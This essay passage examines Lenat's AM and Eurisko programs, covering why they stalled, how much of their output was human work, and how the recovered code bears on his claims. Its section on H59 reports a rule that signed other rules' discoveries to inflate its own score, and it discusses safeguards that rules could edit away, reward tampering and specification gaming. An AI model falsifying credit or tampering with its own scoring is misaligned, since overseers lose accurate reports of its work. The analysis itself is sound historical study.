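Every record in Eurisko had a slot called MyCreator, which named the person or rule that had created it. Lenat wanted the program to look for patterns in this kind of information, such as which rules tended to produce good results. Lenat and Johnson both describe H59 as a rule that put its own name in this slot, but Lenat says it did so on conjectures and Johnson says on the concepts with the highest Worth.

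Lenat does not give the formula for crediting discoverers, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three rules start with a Worth of 500, and each valuable conjecture earns its discoverers 50 points. Rule A makes four such conjectures and rule B makes two. Rule C makes none but adds its name to the list of discoverers for all six.

| Rule | Conjectures made | Conjectures signed | Worth if every discoverer gets 50 | Worth if discoverers share the 50 |
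|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 700 | 600 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 600 | 550 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 800 | 650 |

Making the discoverers share the points does not help. C still gains as much as A and B combined, so it still ranks highest. Sharing mainly takes points from the rules that made the conjectures. If every discoverer gets the full 50, C reaches the maximum of 1000 after ten conjectures, whichever rule made them.

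Johnson wrote that the heuristic had in effect learned how to cheat, though this required no plan or understanding. Eurisko made new rules by altering old ones and favored the ones that scored well, so a rule that scored well for a bad reason had the same advantage as a useful one. When rules were otherwise equally suitable, Eurisko chose the one with the higher Worth, and it tried to make broader versions of rules that had often succeeded. H59 could therefore have displaced better rules and produced variants of itself, but Lenat does not report that it did.

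### Why Lenat needed protected code

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might have added.

If Lenat had written a rule that removed the names of false discoverers, it would have been a record like any other rule, which other rules could edit, mark down or delete. It might also have scored badly without any interference, because Eurisko's ratings of its own records took account of wasted processor time and of how many interesting analogies a record had led to. A safeguard takes time on every check and discovers nothing, so it could look like a rule worth dropping.

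Lenat solved this by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. The safeguard then no longer depended on the rules it was supposed to restrain. Protecting this code also went against Eurisko's main idea, that the program could examine and improve every part of itself.

He does not describe what the protected code did, but locking the scoring formula would not have been enough, because H59 had put false information into the records it used without changing the formula itself. To stop H59, the protected code would also have had to control what could write to the discoverer slot, or check each name there against a separate log of which rule had run.

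During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised" experiment, Eurisko also produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to delete.

That was luck, because if the rule had been near the end of the list, it could have removed nearly everything Eurisko had learned about making discoveries before removing itself. Unlike H59, the rule did not inflate its own score, and deleting bad rules was a normal part of Eurisko's work, so a protected scoring system might not have stopped it. A limit on how many rules the program could delete at once would have been more useful.

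### Counting the same reason twice

AM had a related flaw in that it counted a reworded reason twice. For the task of checking the examples of primes, the slot and concept Worths contributed a factor of 630, so a single reason rated 400 gives a priority of 0.4 × 630, or 252. If a second rule gives the same reason in different words, the formula combines them as √(400² + 400²), or about 566, and the priority rises to 0.566 × 630, or about 356. The task then ranks above one with the same factor and a single reason rated 500, which gets 315. It also receives about 36 seconds of processor time instead of 25. Seven wordings would be enough to reach the maximum priority of 630.

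In AM, this could only happen by accident. Lenat wrote all the rules, and they did not change during a run, so no rule could gain from repeating itself. The flaw would matter more in a program that writes its own rules and rewards them for getting their tasks done, because a rule that reworded its reasons would tend to succeed. Eurisko kept AM's system of tasks with reasons, but there is no report of a rule exploiting it this way.

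### Which loopholes were wanted?

H59 is an early example of what researchers now call specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

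By this definition, the crew of 101 was not specification gaming from Lenat's point of view. He wanted to win under the published rules, and he welcomed the extra people because they helped him do that legally. H59 was specification gaming because it exploited the program's measure of its own performance. Lenat wanted a rule's Worth to reflect its usefulness, so he had to stop H59.

However, the distinction depends on whose intentions count. The tournament's organizers presumably wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and they changed the rules because Eurisko's fleet was not plausible. For them, the lifeboat satisfied the letter of the rules but defeated their purpose. Krakovna and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to separate desirable new solutions from undesirable ones. They place both on a spectrum that runs from the flipped block to Move 37, a surprising and pivotal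 move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol.

They also describe *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the stored objective or the signal that reports its success. H59 comes close to this because it did nothing in mathematics or fleet design and only changed the records Eurisko used to assign credit to its rules. The robot arm, by contrast, did move a block and increase the height of the block's bottom face.

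Even in the war game, the task and the evaluator were hard to separate, because Eurisko practiced against Lenat's simulation of Traveller, which was both the game and the scorer. A design that exploited a loophole in the published rules would also work at the tournament, but one that exploited a mistake in Lenat's version of them would not. Both would win simulated battles, so only the tournament could show which kind Eurisko had found.

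In Lenat's chip design experiments, breaking the written rules was sometimes useful. To make sure a circuit will work, chip designers follow spacing rules that are stricter than necessary. Lenat reports that nearly all of Eurisko's designs, including its best ones, broke many of these rules. The designers wanted a working circuit, so a design could fail the specification and still do what they intended. This is the reverse of specification gaming, and a ban on breaking any written rule would have ruled out such designs.

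When Eurisko worked on its own programming language, Lisp, it found a faster way to test whether two things are equal. Lisp has one function that compares the contents of two objects and a faster one that checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko had a rule to use the faster of two functions if it could often replace the slower one. Substituting the faster equality test sometimes improved Eurisko's code, but most of the substitutions were bugs. An evaluator that measures only speed would count both the improvements and the bugs as progress. Eurisko later defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for programmers.

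The hardest case to classify is a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. While making a piece of code more general, Eurisko had removed the checks that a position was inside the grid representing the chip. As a result, cells on the right edge counted as neighbors of cells on the left edge, and the flip-flop relied on those connections. Eurisko had created this mistake in its evaluator through an ordinary attempt at improvement, rather than finding one that already existed. The design is no use on a flat chip, but Lenat worked out that it would function on the surface of a Möbius strip.

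## Why did the programs stall or drift?

Lenat could find a rule like H59 and stop it. He had more trouble explaining why AM and Eurisko stalled after making their best discoveries. A program *stalls* when it keeps running but finds nothing more of value. It *drifts* when it moves towards work that it scores highly but its designer does not value. AM did both, and Lenat and others offered several explanations over the next decade.

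### Loops, lulls and collapse

After AM rated Compose, its operation for chaining two operations, as interesting, it looked for examples by picking two operations to join. It picked Compose for both, which produced an operation that joins three. AM then composed that operation with itself to get one that joins five. Lenat thought this had almost no use, but AM could have continued to nine, seventeen and so on.

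The empty set caused a similar loop. AM formed the concept of things that are both an empty set and something else, and found that this was the empty set again. It rated the result highly and repeated the step with one concept after another. A person would soon have guessed that the answer is always the empty set, but AM did not make that conjecture. Lenat decided that any regular behavior was a sign of trouble, and a rule based on this idea stopped most of the loops.

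AM also had the opposite problem of switching subjects too readily. It might be developing two at once, such as primes and the numbers with unusually many divisors. Work on a subject often goes through a lull before a valuable result, and during the lull its tasks lose priority. AM then switched to the other subject, stayed until that one reached a lull, and switched back. Lenat's "focus of attention" bonus for staying on topic had only a small effect. The task of checking the examples of primes had a priority of 408, and an extra reason rated 200 would raise that to 427. This increase is enough to move a task ahead of others with similar priority, but not to keep AM on a subject through a long lull.

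The two patches have opposite effects. As Lenat noted, together they make AM continue what it was just doing, but not for too long. They don't specify when it should stop, because a dead end and a lull before a discovery can produce the same ratings.

AM had very few rules for deciding that a line of work was finished. A concept's Worth fell slowly unless something interesting happened to it, and AM deleted the concept only if its Worth was low and memory had run out. Such deletions happened only near the end of a run, when AM usually collapsed for several reasons, including lack of memory.

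By then AM had advanced what Lenat counted as two levels, from sets to numbers and from numbers to primes and divisibility. In geometry it advanced one level. Users could not get it much further by changing its priorities. When a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, it went over elementary facts, such as (A ∪ B) ∪ C = A ∪ (B ∪ C), and did not reach infinite sets or any other advanced idea.

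### Did AM need new heuristics?

In his thesis, Lenat wrote that a lack of rules for making new rules had limited AM more than time or memory. AM's rules dealt with sets, operations and concepts in general. AM could define primes but could not write rules for studying them, so it had to use rules meant for much broader concepts. Haase later summarized this diagnosis by saying that AM's concepts had developed beyond what its heuristics could handle.

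Eurisko offers some evidence that very general rules are weak. It stored the most general methods, such as "generate candidates and test them", as rules with a Worth like any other rule. Lenat reports that few of them ever produced a useful result, so their Worths were fairly low. He usually found it more efficient to give the program a specific rule for a new situation.

AM's inability to write new rules doesn't fully explain why it stalled. From 1976, Lenat tried to add this ability by letting heuristics modify one another, but "time after time, the results were terrible". The new rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. So the first explanation holds only in a weaker form, that AM lacked *good* new rules, and it doesn't explain why good ones were so hard to produce.

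### Short programs and lucky edits

By 1983 Lenat thought the answer lay in Lisp. AM defined each mathematical concept with a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The definition of "set of sets" was:

`(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set))))`

This tests whether *s* is a set and whether every member of *s* is also a set. In Lenat's example, AM generalizes the concept by replacing the word "Set" with "List", which gives the definition of a list of lists. Other small edits to this definition also make sense:

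| Edit | Resulting concept |
|---|---|
| None | A set whose members are all sets |
| "List" for "Set" in both places | A list whose members are all lists |
| "List" for "Set" in the second place only | A set whose members are all lists |
| Drop the first condition | Anything whose members are all sets |
| Drop the second condition | Any set |

AM edited pieces of Lisp code and then checked what concept the new code described. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produced another sensible mathematical idea. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. He also attached little significance to its discovery of arithmetic, because he had given it bags, which are a natural way to represent numbers.

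As AM built on its own concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the share of new concepts that were useful (the *hit rate*) fell. To see why length matters, suppose a short definition has 5 words that AM can change, with 20 possible replacements for each. If 10 of these 100 possible edits are useful, the hit rate is 10%. A definition with 100 such words allows 2,000 edits, so if 10 are still useful, the hit rate is 0.5%.

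Heuristics were even harder to edit. Each consisted mainly of two blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these blocks were over a page long. This would explain why Lenat's early attempts to have heuristics rewrite each other went so badly. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* also emphasizes the role of representation in forming theories.

To remedy this, Lenat split the blocks into many small slots. For example, he noticed that many rules printed a message near the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved those commands into it. Over several years, the average slot shrank from 60 lines of code to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce a high share of useful heuristics. Eurisko learned to add slots too, on average one for every seven heuristics it found.

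The best evidence for this explanation comes from Eurisko's attempts to improve Lisp programs. Eurisko succeeded only with functions that Lenat had already split into labeled slots. When it edited a large block of ordinary code, it almost always broke something, even though the program and its editing operations were the same in both cases. Lenat describes this difference but gives no counts.

A low hit rate doesn't have to stop a program, however. In chip design, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, yet Lenat considered it one of Eurisko's most successful fields. The effort needed to test each candidate also matters. Lenat estimated that testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was any good.

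### Eurisko's 500 hours of mathematics

Eurisko could write rules and had small slots, so its work on mathematics tested both explanations. Lenat gave it the set theory AM had started with. He, Simon and the mathematician W. W. Bledsoe had also condensed most of AM's heuristics into 50. Eurisko spent about half its time repeating the kind of work AM had done. It split the other half about equally between awful concepts and attempts at new heuristics and slots.

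After running for about 500 hours, Eurisko had examined another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. People who later inspected those 200 agreed. Lenat counted 11 of them as valuable new heuristics and 7 as useful new kinds of slot. That is about one valuable heuristic every 45 hours.

One of the heuristics came from Eurisko's experience with multiplication, which was quick to compute, while its inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, was slow. Under this heuristic, if you are going to use an inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. The advice is sensible but applies to any slow operation, not just those on numbers. Lenat wrote that "sadly" Eurisko had devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

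Three of the new slots were for functions that gave the same result for every input, returned the input unchanged, or did exactly the same as the function Eurisko had made them from. Eurisko needed these slots because it created such functions so often. Many of its other "new" concepts turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had.

Eurisko stayed on a subject better than AM did. Each topic had its own agenda, and the program worked on one topic for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. Lenat wanted this because a researcher who leaves every field when results slow will make only superficial discoveries. But Eurisko could still exhaust a topic. It had split its games agenda in two, with one part for the Traveller war game. As it ran out of things to try in Traveller, that part shrank, and days later Eurisko merged it back into the general games agenda.

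Lenat suggested that Eurisko's results in mathematics were disappointing either because people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly or because he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way. The first reason is not very convincing because it explains only why Eurisko found nothing new to mathematicians. AM had rediscovered plenty of known concepts, so Eurisko could have rediscovered some of the powerful heuristics that number theorists already use.

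Lenat concluded that discovery programs do best in fields that are little explored, too large to search exhaustively, and easy to simulate. The war game and chip design met these criteria best. He admitted that using the criteria to explain his results was circular, since he had derived them from those results.

### Could AM build on its own concepts?

Haase called the explanation based on Lisp correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought AM's more important achievement was defining numbers and primes, because these focused its later work. He argued that a program must be able to feed its new concepts back into the process that made them, or it will get stuck at one level.

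Some of AM's rules met this condition. One created a concept for the things that are both X and Y, and AM could apply the same rule to the result. Another narrowed the inputs to an operation. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, which led to Goldbach's conjecture.

AM used Canonize, the operation that had turned lists into numbers, only once. Canonize could try only a few fixed kinds of change to a list, such as reordering its members. Each number was a list of identical Ts, and reordering the Ts changed nothing. Haase describes these numbers as "structureless" and concludes that Canonize's first success made it obsolete.

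Canonize also failed to record what it had found. It produced the bag (T T T T T), but AM had no concept of "all lists with five members". Lenat made that connection himself when he named the bags "numbers". Haase designed Cyrano to create an explicit class of all five-member lists and to extend operations to such classes. Joining a list of two members to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. He expected Cyrano could then group numbers, for example by their remainder after division, and build fractions from pairs of numbers.

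These further steps were predictions. Haase's first version of Cyrano reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He was still developing the improved version in 1987, and it was not yet advanced enough to show how it should choose among possible new concepts.

Haase explains well why Canonize could not repeat its success, but there is less evidence that the same fault caused AM as a whole to stall. He wrote that it had crippled many of AM's most powerful heuristics, but Canonize is his only example, and he accepted that many heuristics in AM and Eurisko did not have the fault. He also expected any such search to become less effective as it accumulated concepts, so that the program would eventually have to revise its own rules. This is close to Lenat's original diagnosis.

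### Did the programs know too little?

In 1984 Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. Its aim was to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, such as the fact that water flows downhill. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, he started it to supply Eurisko with general knowledge.

The argument for Cyc came with a new explanation of the stall. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program that knows little can learn only slowly. They thought AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods but too little knowledge to apply them to. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is small and too far from the trees to spread. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) compared Eurisko, which knew about ten thousand things, with a six-year-old, who by his estimate knew about a billion.

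In 1976 Lenat had already listed AM's lack of new rules as one of its limits, followed by its lack of real-world situations to draw on for analogies. By 1987 the second limit had become the main one.

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would first enter a large body of knowledge, then the system would learn mostly by reading, and finally it would make its own discoveries. They estimated that the first stage would take about a decade and two centuries of combined working time, and cost $50 million. In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, and to start learning mostly by itself then. Cyc did not meet that schedule. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that people had entered about a million facts and rules by hand, which took a century of combined work.

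Cyc's slow progress doesn't refute Lenat's explanation, since Cyc may have had too little knowledge or the wrong kind. A direct test would be to run Eurisko again with Cyc's knowledge, but Lenat's 1989 paper does not report such a run. The war game is some evidence against his explanation, because he himself had thought that Eurisko's *lack* of common sense helped it there. But he wanted the knowledge so that a program could keep making discoveries across many fields, which is harder than succeeding in one artificial game.

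### What does Eurisko's fading say about self-improving AI?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how fast a self-improving AI might advance. Yudkowsky thought that a single system could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected more gradual progress, with many projects building on each other's work. Eurisko was a possible objection to Yudkowsky's view, because it could rewrite its own rules and had still stopped making progress.

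In the post "Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky answered that Eurisko's improvements to itself had not led to enough further improvements. This did not surprise him, because Eurisko changed itself by trial and error and simple rules, without anything like a human programmer's understanding. He expected very different behavior from a system that could redesign itself as skillfully as people could.

Elsewhere in the debate he used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes fewer than one further split on average. Similarly, if 50 rules lead to 10 good new ones, and those 10 lead to 2, the process ends after about a dozen new rules. But if 50 lead to 60, those 60 lead to 72, and the number keeps growing. On this view, Eurisko was below the threshold and a more capable system could be above it.

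Hanson defended Lenat's own conclusion in the post "I Heart CYC". He found it reasonable that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated clever designs. If so, progress depends on accumulating a lot of knowledge, which is hard for a small project to do quickly.

Eurisko's record shows that a program needs more than the ability to rewrite its own rules to keep improving, and both men accepted that. It can't show which of them was right about what was missing, because Eurisko lacked both broad knowledge and skill at redesigning itself. Lenat reported only the total number of valuable heuristics from the mathematics run, 11, and not when Eurisko found each one, so we can't tell whether the early ones helped it find the later ones faster.

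Language models have since acquired broad knowledge from text, without the hand-built knowledge base that Lenat thought had to come first. Research agents built on these models are therefore a better test than Eurisko of whether broad knowledge keeps a discovery program from stalling.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat had given three different explanations of AM's performance and that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. He suggested a fourth, that AM's operations for creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that even a search without heuristics would have found them with a tolerable amount of computation. He thought Lisp didn't matter, because AM rarely edited its definitions, and that knowledge of the world didn't matter either.

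His evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen's program applied a set of operations by brute force, without editing the definitions of its starting concepts. It found addition, multiplication, division, square roots and more, including logarithms, which AM never had.

Shen's result shows that a program can reach arithmetic without lucky edits to Lisp code. But AM got from equality to numbers by deleting a condition from a definition, so the result doesn't show that AM did without such edits. Shen's program also didn't have to pick out the few results worth pursuing, which was the purpose of AM's heuristics. Dietterich was mainly explaining AM's success. His idea would also explain the stall if interesting concepts become rarer further from the starting point, but that needs a separate test.

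Eurisko could write new rules and still found no powerful ones for mathematics, which rules out the simplest version of Lenat's first explanation. The evidence also supports the claim that long definitions lower the hit rate. But Eurisko did not stay productive in mathematics even with short slots, so something else must have limited it too. That could have been its knowledge, the choice of field or the way Lenat had organized the mathematics, but he never varied these separately.

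For AM, even lack of memory remains a possible cause. Lenat thought it was a minor one, but AM's usual runs ended too early to show what it would have found with more memory. Researchers may now be able to check by running the recovered code on a modern computer with far more memory. They could also count how many of AM's concepts came from edited definitions and, in a separate test, replace Canonize with a version like Haase's.

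## How much of the discovery was the human's work?

The explanations for AM's stall all assume that the program worked as Lenat described it. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984) that his description could not be complete. They complained that AI researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating clearly which ideas made them work, and they used AM as their example because its techniques were obscure despite its performance.

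### Did the thesis describe the real program?

Ritchie and Hanna listed the places where the rules and control scheme in Lenat's thesis did not fit what AM must have done to get its results. Lenat answered them in a draft dated October 1982, so he must have seen their paper well before it came out. He wrote that AM's code now sent "shivers down my spine" and that he strongly agreed with the moral of the critique, though he wished they had picked someone else's program. He granted that some of his reporting was sloppy, but thought it was not *too* sloppy, since the critics had often worked out the right answer for themselves.

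Some of AM's rules had conditions such as "after trying to...", and it was unclear how such a rule could take account of what the other rules for the same task had already tried. Lenat explained that AM ran all the rules for a task in order and then ran them all again. AM also kept a detailed record of its work on the task, so a rule could check that no other rule had found anything.

Another question was how AM handled its "Suggest" rules, which proposed new tasks. Lenat replied that he had moved them around from month to month and ended up with one big list. AM ran the whole list when the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. Because AM relied on these rules when it ran low on promising tasks, they were an important part of how it chose its direction.

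The thesis lists 242 heuristics, but Lenat's draft puts the number of separately coded rules at about 150, some of them very big. One block of code might combine three rules for finding examples, which he separated only for the printed list. Combining rules also limited his experiments. He wrote in *Evaluating AM* (1979), a revised chapter of the thesis, that it kept him from easily recording every use of each heuristic and the result.

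The most important gap concerned how AM wrote and tested small Lisp programs. Lenat replied that the steps the critics found obscure were "at the heart of why and how AM worked", and referred readers to his earlier papers. He had started AM as a thesis on automatic programming. His description used the word "hack", which could suggest a trick for getting a particular result, but he said he had meant knowledge about writing code in his version of Lisp, not anything specific to mathematics or to AM's behavior.

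Lenat insisted that he had described the control scheme correctly and had only given too little detail about the rules. His own answers suggest otherwise, since running the rules twice and running the Suggest rules at a threshold both concern control. He may well be right that the code contained no tricks aimed at particular discoveries, but a reader of the thesis can't check this, because the English version of a rule may leave out some of what its code does.

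*Artificial Intelligence* published the critique in its August 1984 issue, directly before Lenat and Brown's paper on why AM appeared to work. By then Lenat attributed much of AM's apparent success to the close match between Lisp and mathematics. If he was right, the critics had asked about the part of AM that mattered most.

### Who turned the Ts into numbers?

When AM moved from sets to arithmetic, it produced bags of identical symbols, such as (T T T), which Lenat named "Numbers". Haase argued that the name supplied a meaning the program lacked. A person sees (T T T) as standing for what all collections of three things have in common. AM had a special kind of bag with some interesting properties, but no concept of the collections each bag could stand for.

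Haase admitted that someone could call this "merely a philosophical complaint". If the program treats the bags as we treat numbers, it may not matter who supplied the interpretation. AM's arithmetic did not depend on the word "number". According to *Results* (1976), another chapter of the thesis, AM also built a function called Size that turned a collection into its bag of Ts, so it could at least find the number for a given list.

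In a footnote to his thesis, Lenat defined "discovering" a concept as singling it out, for example by defining it, and deciding that it was worth investigating. AM's bags of Ts meet both conditions. But the definition doesn't require a program to know what a concept is good for, so "AM discovered numbers" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

The names greatly affected how impressive AM's output looked, though they didn't change the mathematics. AM's own names for multiplication and squaring were Parallel-join2(Bags, Bags, Proj2) and Self-Times. *Results* credits the user with six new names in its list of tasks, including "the unique factorization theorem" and "Goldbach's conjecture". AM had found that a certain operation on its examples always gave a set with one member, and that another never gave an empty set. Lenat recognized these patterns as famous statements. He could recognize only what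 he already knew, so a valuable pattern without a famous name would have been easier for him to miss.

Numbers were also one of the few weak links in AM's chain of discoveries. Lenat noted that AM could reach multiplication and primes by several independent routes. For example, every number above 0 seemed to be a sum of smaller numbers, and AM once defined primes as the exceptions to a similar rule for products: the numbers above 1 that are not a product of two smaller ones. But all these routes started from numbers, so they depended on the step that Haase criticized.

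### How unguided were AM's runs?

Lenat wrote in *Evaluating AM* that all the discoveries he reported came from "totally unguided runs". A user who guided AM as well as possible could make it two or three times faster, but Lenat considered this unfair because such guidance relied on hindsight. In *Results* he wrote that during its best run AM always took the top task and received no help from the user.

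The task list in the same chapter contradicts the last part. During that run, the user gave AM three faster algorithms, for finding square roots, finding all the ways to factor a number, and listing a number's divisors. AM had already found some examples with slower methods, so the user was not choosing its direction. But AM allotted only about 30 seconds to an average task, so a faster method gave it more examples to learn from.

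A faster way to list divisors probably mattered for AM's work on primes. AM raised the Worth of primes after finding a pattern in the numbers with exactly three divisors, of which it found 11 in one session. Such numbers are always squares of primes, so any 11 of them include at least one as large as 31², or 961. AM's first method for listing divisors was to find every way to factor a number and then combine the results. That method might have been too slow to find enough examples to make the pattern convincing.

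AM also got help from its user while it ran. It found the rule for odd numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way only after Lenat told it to keep going. Lenat also wrote that AM produced much nicer results in geometry when the user pushed it toward that subject. One of AM's two best ideas, applying Goldbach's conjecture to angles, came from geometry, so the user may have pushed AM toward it.

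Even a completely unguided run depended on work that Lenat did between runs. He estimated that the project had taken 2,500 hours of human work, including 500 for coding and 600 for modifying, debugging and experimenting. It had also used about 500 hours of processor time, and a typical run took about one hour, so he had many chances to watch AM, change something and start again. The run he published in most detail was perhaps the best overall. "Unguided" describes only what happened during a run, not how AM came to have its rules. BACON's users similarly influenced its results by preparing its data before it started.

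People also did much of the work after a run. Lenat wrote that AM's best ideas reached their full potential only because a human developed them by hand, as he did with numbers that have unusually many divisors. He concluded that programs like AM might be most useful as creative assistants to experts.

Lenat's statements about how much new mathematics AM produced are inconsistent. In the overview of his thesis, he wrote that AM found nothing new to humanity purely on its own, although it inspired a couple of new results. In *Evaluating AM*, he credited it with a couple of ideas that were new to humanity. The claim in the overview is easier to defend, because Ramanujan had already studied numbers with many divisors and Lenat called the result about angles esoteric.

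### How much of Eurisko's fleet was Lenat's?

Lenat was more open about his role in Eurisko's war-game victories. He chose the topic of games by pointing to it with a cursor. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results and, by his account, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he "understood and liked". He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

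If Lenat stepped in once for every 12 hours that Eurisko ran, he did so about 108 times during its 1,300 hours of fleet design. With Johnson's figure of about 10,000 battles, that is roughly once every 90 battles. This assumes that he kept to the same schedule throughout and that only one machine ran at a time, but he wrote that Eurisko ran overnight on "one or more" machines. With two machines running every night, he would have stepped in on only about 54 mornings, and with three about 36.

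Eurisko's record for the energy gun shows that Lenat created it on June 4, 1981, a month before the first tournament, which took place on the July 4 weekend. He was therefore still entering basic weapons at that point, which left about 30 nights to run Eurisko with all of them. One machine running 12 hours a night would have run for 360 hours. The remaining hours must have come from extra machines or from work on the 1982 fleet.

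These figures count sessions, and Lenat may have changed one rule or dozens in each. He does not say how many rules he deleted, how much he raised the Worth of those he liked, or how he arrived at 60/40. By his account, every new idea in the fleets was Eurisko's, including the rules behind the designs, and the program usually worked out for itself which ideas mattered. He says he spotted the value of the others and removed mistakes that Eurisko would have needed a very long time to fix alone.

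If so, the weeding mainly saved time, but the tournament date was fixed, so the time saved could have decided the result. The weeding could also have steered the search, since Eurisko favored rules with a high Worth and Lenat was raising the Worth of rules that made sense to him. But he had never played the game, so he could not have been passing on an experienced player's tactics. Nobody reported running Eurisko without the weeding, so we can't separate these effects. The runner-up's similar fleet in 1981 is some evidence that a person could have won alone.

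In chip design, people chose the language in which Eurisko described its devices, and therefore what it searched through. At first it combined small regions of material and electric fields, and quickly reinvented well-known devices such as a common type of transistor. Lenat explained that these devices were short sentences in the language his team had defined. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who advised the team, soon decided that this level of description was too low. The team switched to describing the paths along which current flows, on the understanding that Gibbons could find a way to build any interesting design. After this change, Eurisko found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which became the basic building block of the team's chip designs.

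Lenat also edited Eurisko's mathematics. The program discovered most of its concepts in number theory, and he "hand-smoothed" them afterwards. For example, he replaced a slow factoring method with a faster one, much as AM's user had given it faster algorithms.

### Why did nobody settle this at the time?

Dietterich called AM a success for AI because it did interesting and novel things, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. This is slightly unfair to Lenat, who did experiment on AM, although he was testing his own program.

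Other researchers would have found such tests difficult. Lenat warned that only someone familiar with AM's Lisp code could set them up. According to White_Flame, AM was available to people at Stanford, but Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, and papers on the two programs avoided technical details. Haase's first reconstruction fell well short of AM's reported performance, perhaps because the published descriptions left out something important or because his version had faults of its own. Ritchie (1991) noted in *Learning from am* that very little later work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough.

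One easy check did not require the code. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had asked other psychiatrists to rate transcripts of conversations with PARRY, his simulation of a paranoid patient. Lenat suggested in *Evaluating AM* that someone could do the same for AM, but nobody had. Mathematicians could still rate the traces in his thesis. Ideally they would see AM's original names for its concepts, so that familiar words like "primes" would not influence their ratings.

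### What has the recovered code shown?

White_Flame, who found the code of both programs in the Stanford archive in 2023, described it as dense and often uncommented, but thought it might be complete. Lenat's directories there also hold files related to Traveller. The papers of the computer historian Herbert Stoyan include another set of AM documents, which could be used to check the archived version.

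Seveno4 got Eurisko running again in 2024. The instructions for it explain how to compile the program, start it, choose how much it prints and stop it. Neither the instructions nor White_Flame's page reports any discoveries. The rerun therefore confirms that Eurisko was a working program, but it has not yet confirmed or contradicted Lenat's account of what Eurisko found.

So far, Lenat's own documents have corrected the published story more than the code has. His draft reply reduced the 242 heuristics to about 150 blocks of code, and his task list shows that the "no help" run included help. The main claims rest on evidence of very different strength:

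| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AM reached numbers, primes and unique factorization | Lenat's printed traces | Running the recovered AM |
| AM did this without guidance | Lenat's word; his task list shows three algorithms from the user | Running AM without answering its requests |
| AM's rules were not aimed at particular discoveries | Lenat's word and his geometry experiment | Reading the code |
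| Eurisko's fleets won in 1981 and 1982 | Public tournaments | Checking the organizers' records |
| Eurisko deserved 40% of the credit | Lenat's estimate | Designing fleets without the weeding |
| H59 signed other rules' work | Lenat's word, in print and to Johnson | Finding H59 in the saved files |
| Eurisko found 11 valuable heuristics in mathematics | Lenat's word | Finding them in saved files or a new run |

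The traces are better evidence than a summary, partly because they include mistakes. In the best run, AM conjectured that if several numbers multiply to give a perfect square, each must be a square too. This is false, since 2 × 8 = 16. But Lenat chose which runs to print and left out some of the duller tasks, so the traces are weak evidence of how AM usually performed.

The tournaments are the strongest outside evidence, because Lenat's opponents and the organizers could have contradicted him. He also cites a 1981 article in a Traveller magazine that lists the whole winning fleet. This evidence shows that the fleet was good, but not whether Eurisko or Lenat designed it.

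Eurisko's saved records might help answer that question, because each has a slot for the person or rule that created it. If files from the long runs survive, researchers could count how many records Lenat created and how many the program created. The count would leave out rules he had deleted, and a record he later edited by hand might still name Eurisko as its creator. Researchers would also have to check the creators' names against the times and tasks in the records, because H59 had falsified this kind of information.

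## How do present-day research agents choose their questions, and do they stall?

Research agents built on language models have the broad knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko lacked, but whether they stall still depends heavily on the task. When researchers asked a model for thousands of research ideas in 2024, it soon began to repeat itself. In 2026, agents solved more than two hundred open, well-defined mathematical problems that people had given them.

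### Who decides what the agents study?

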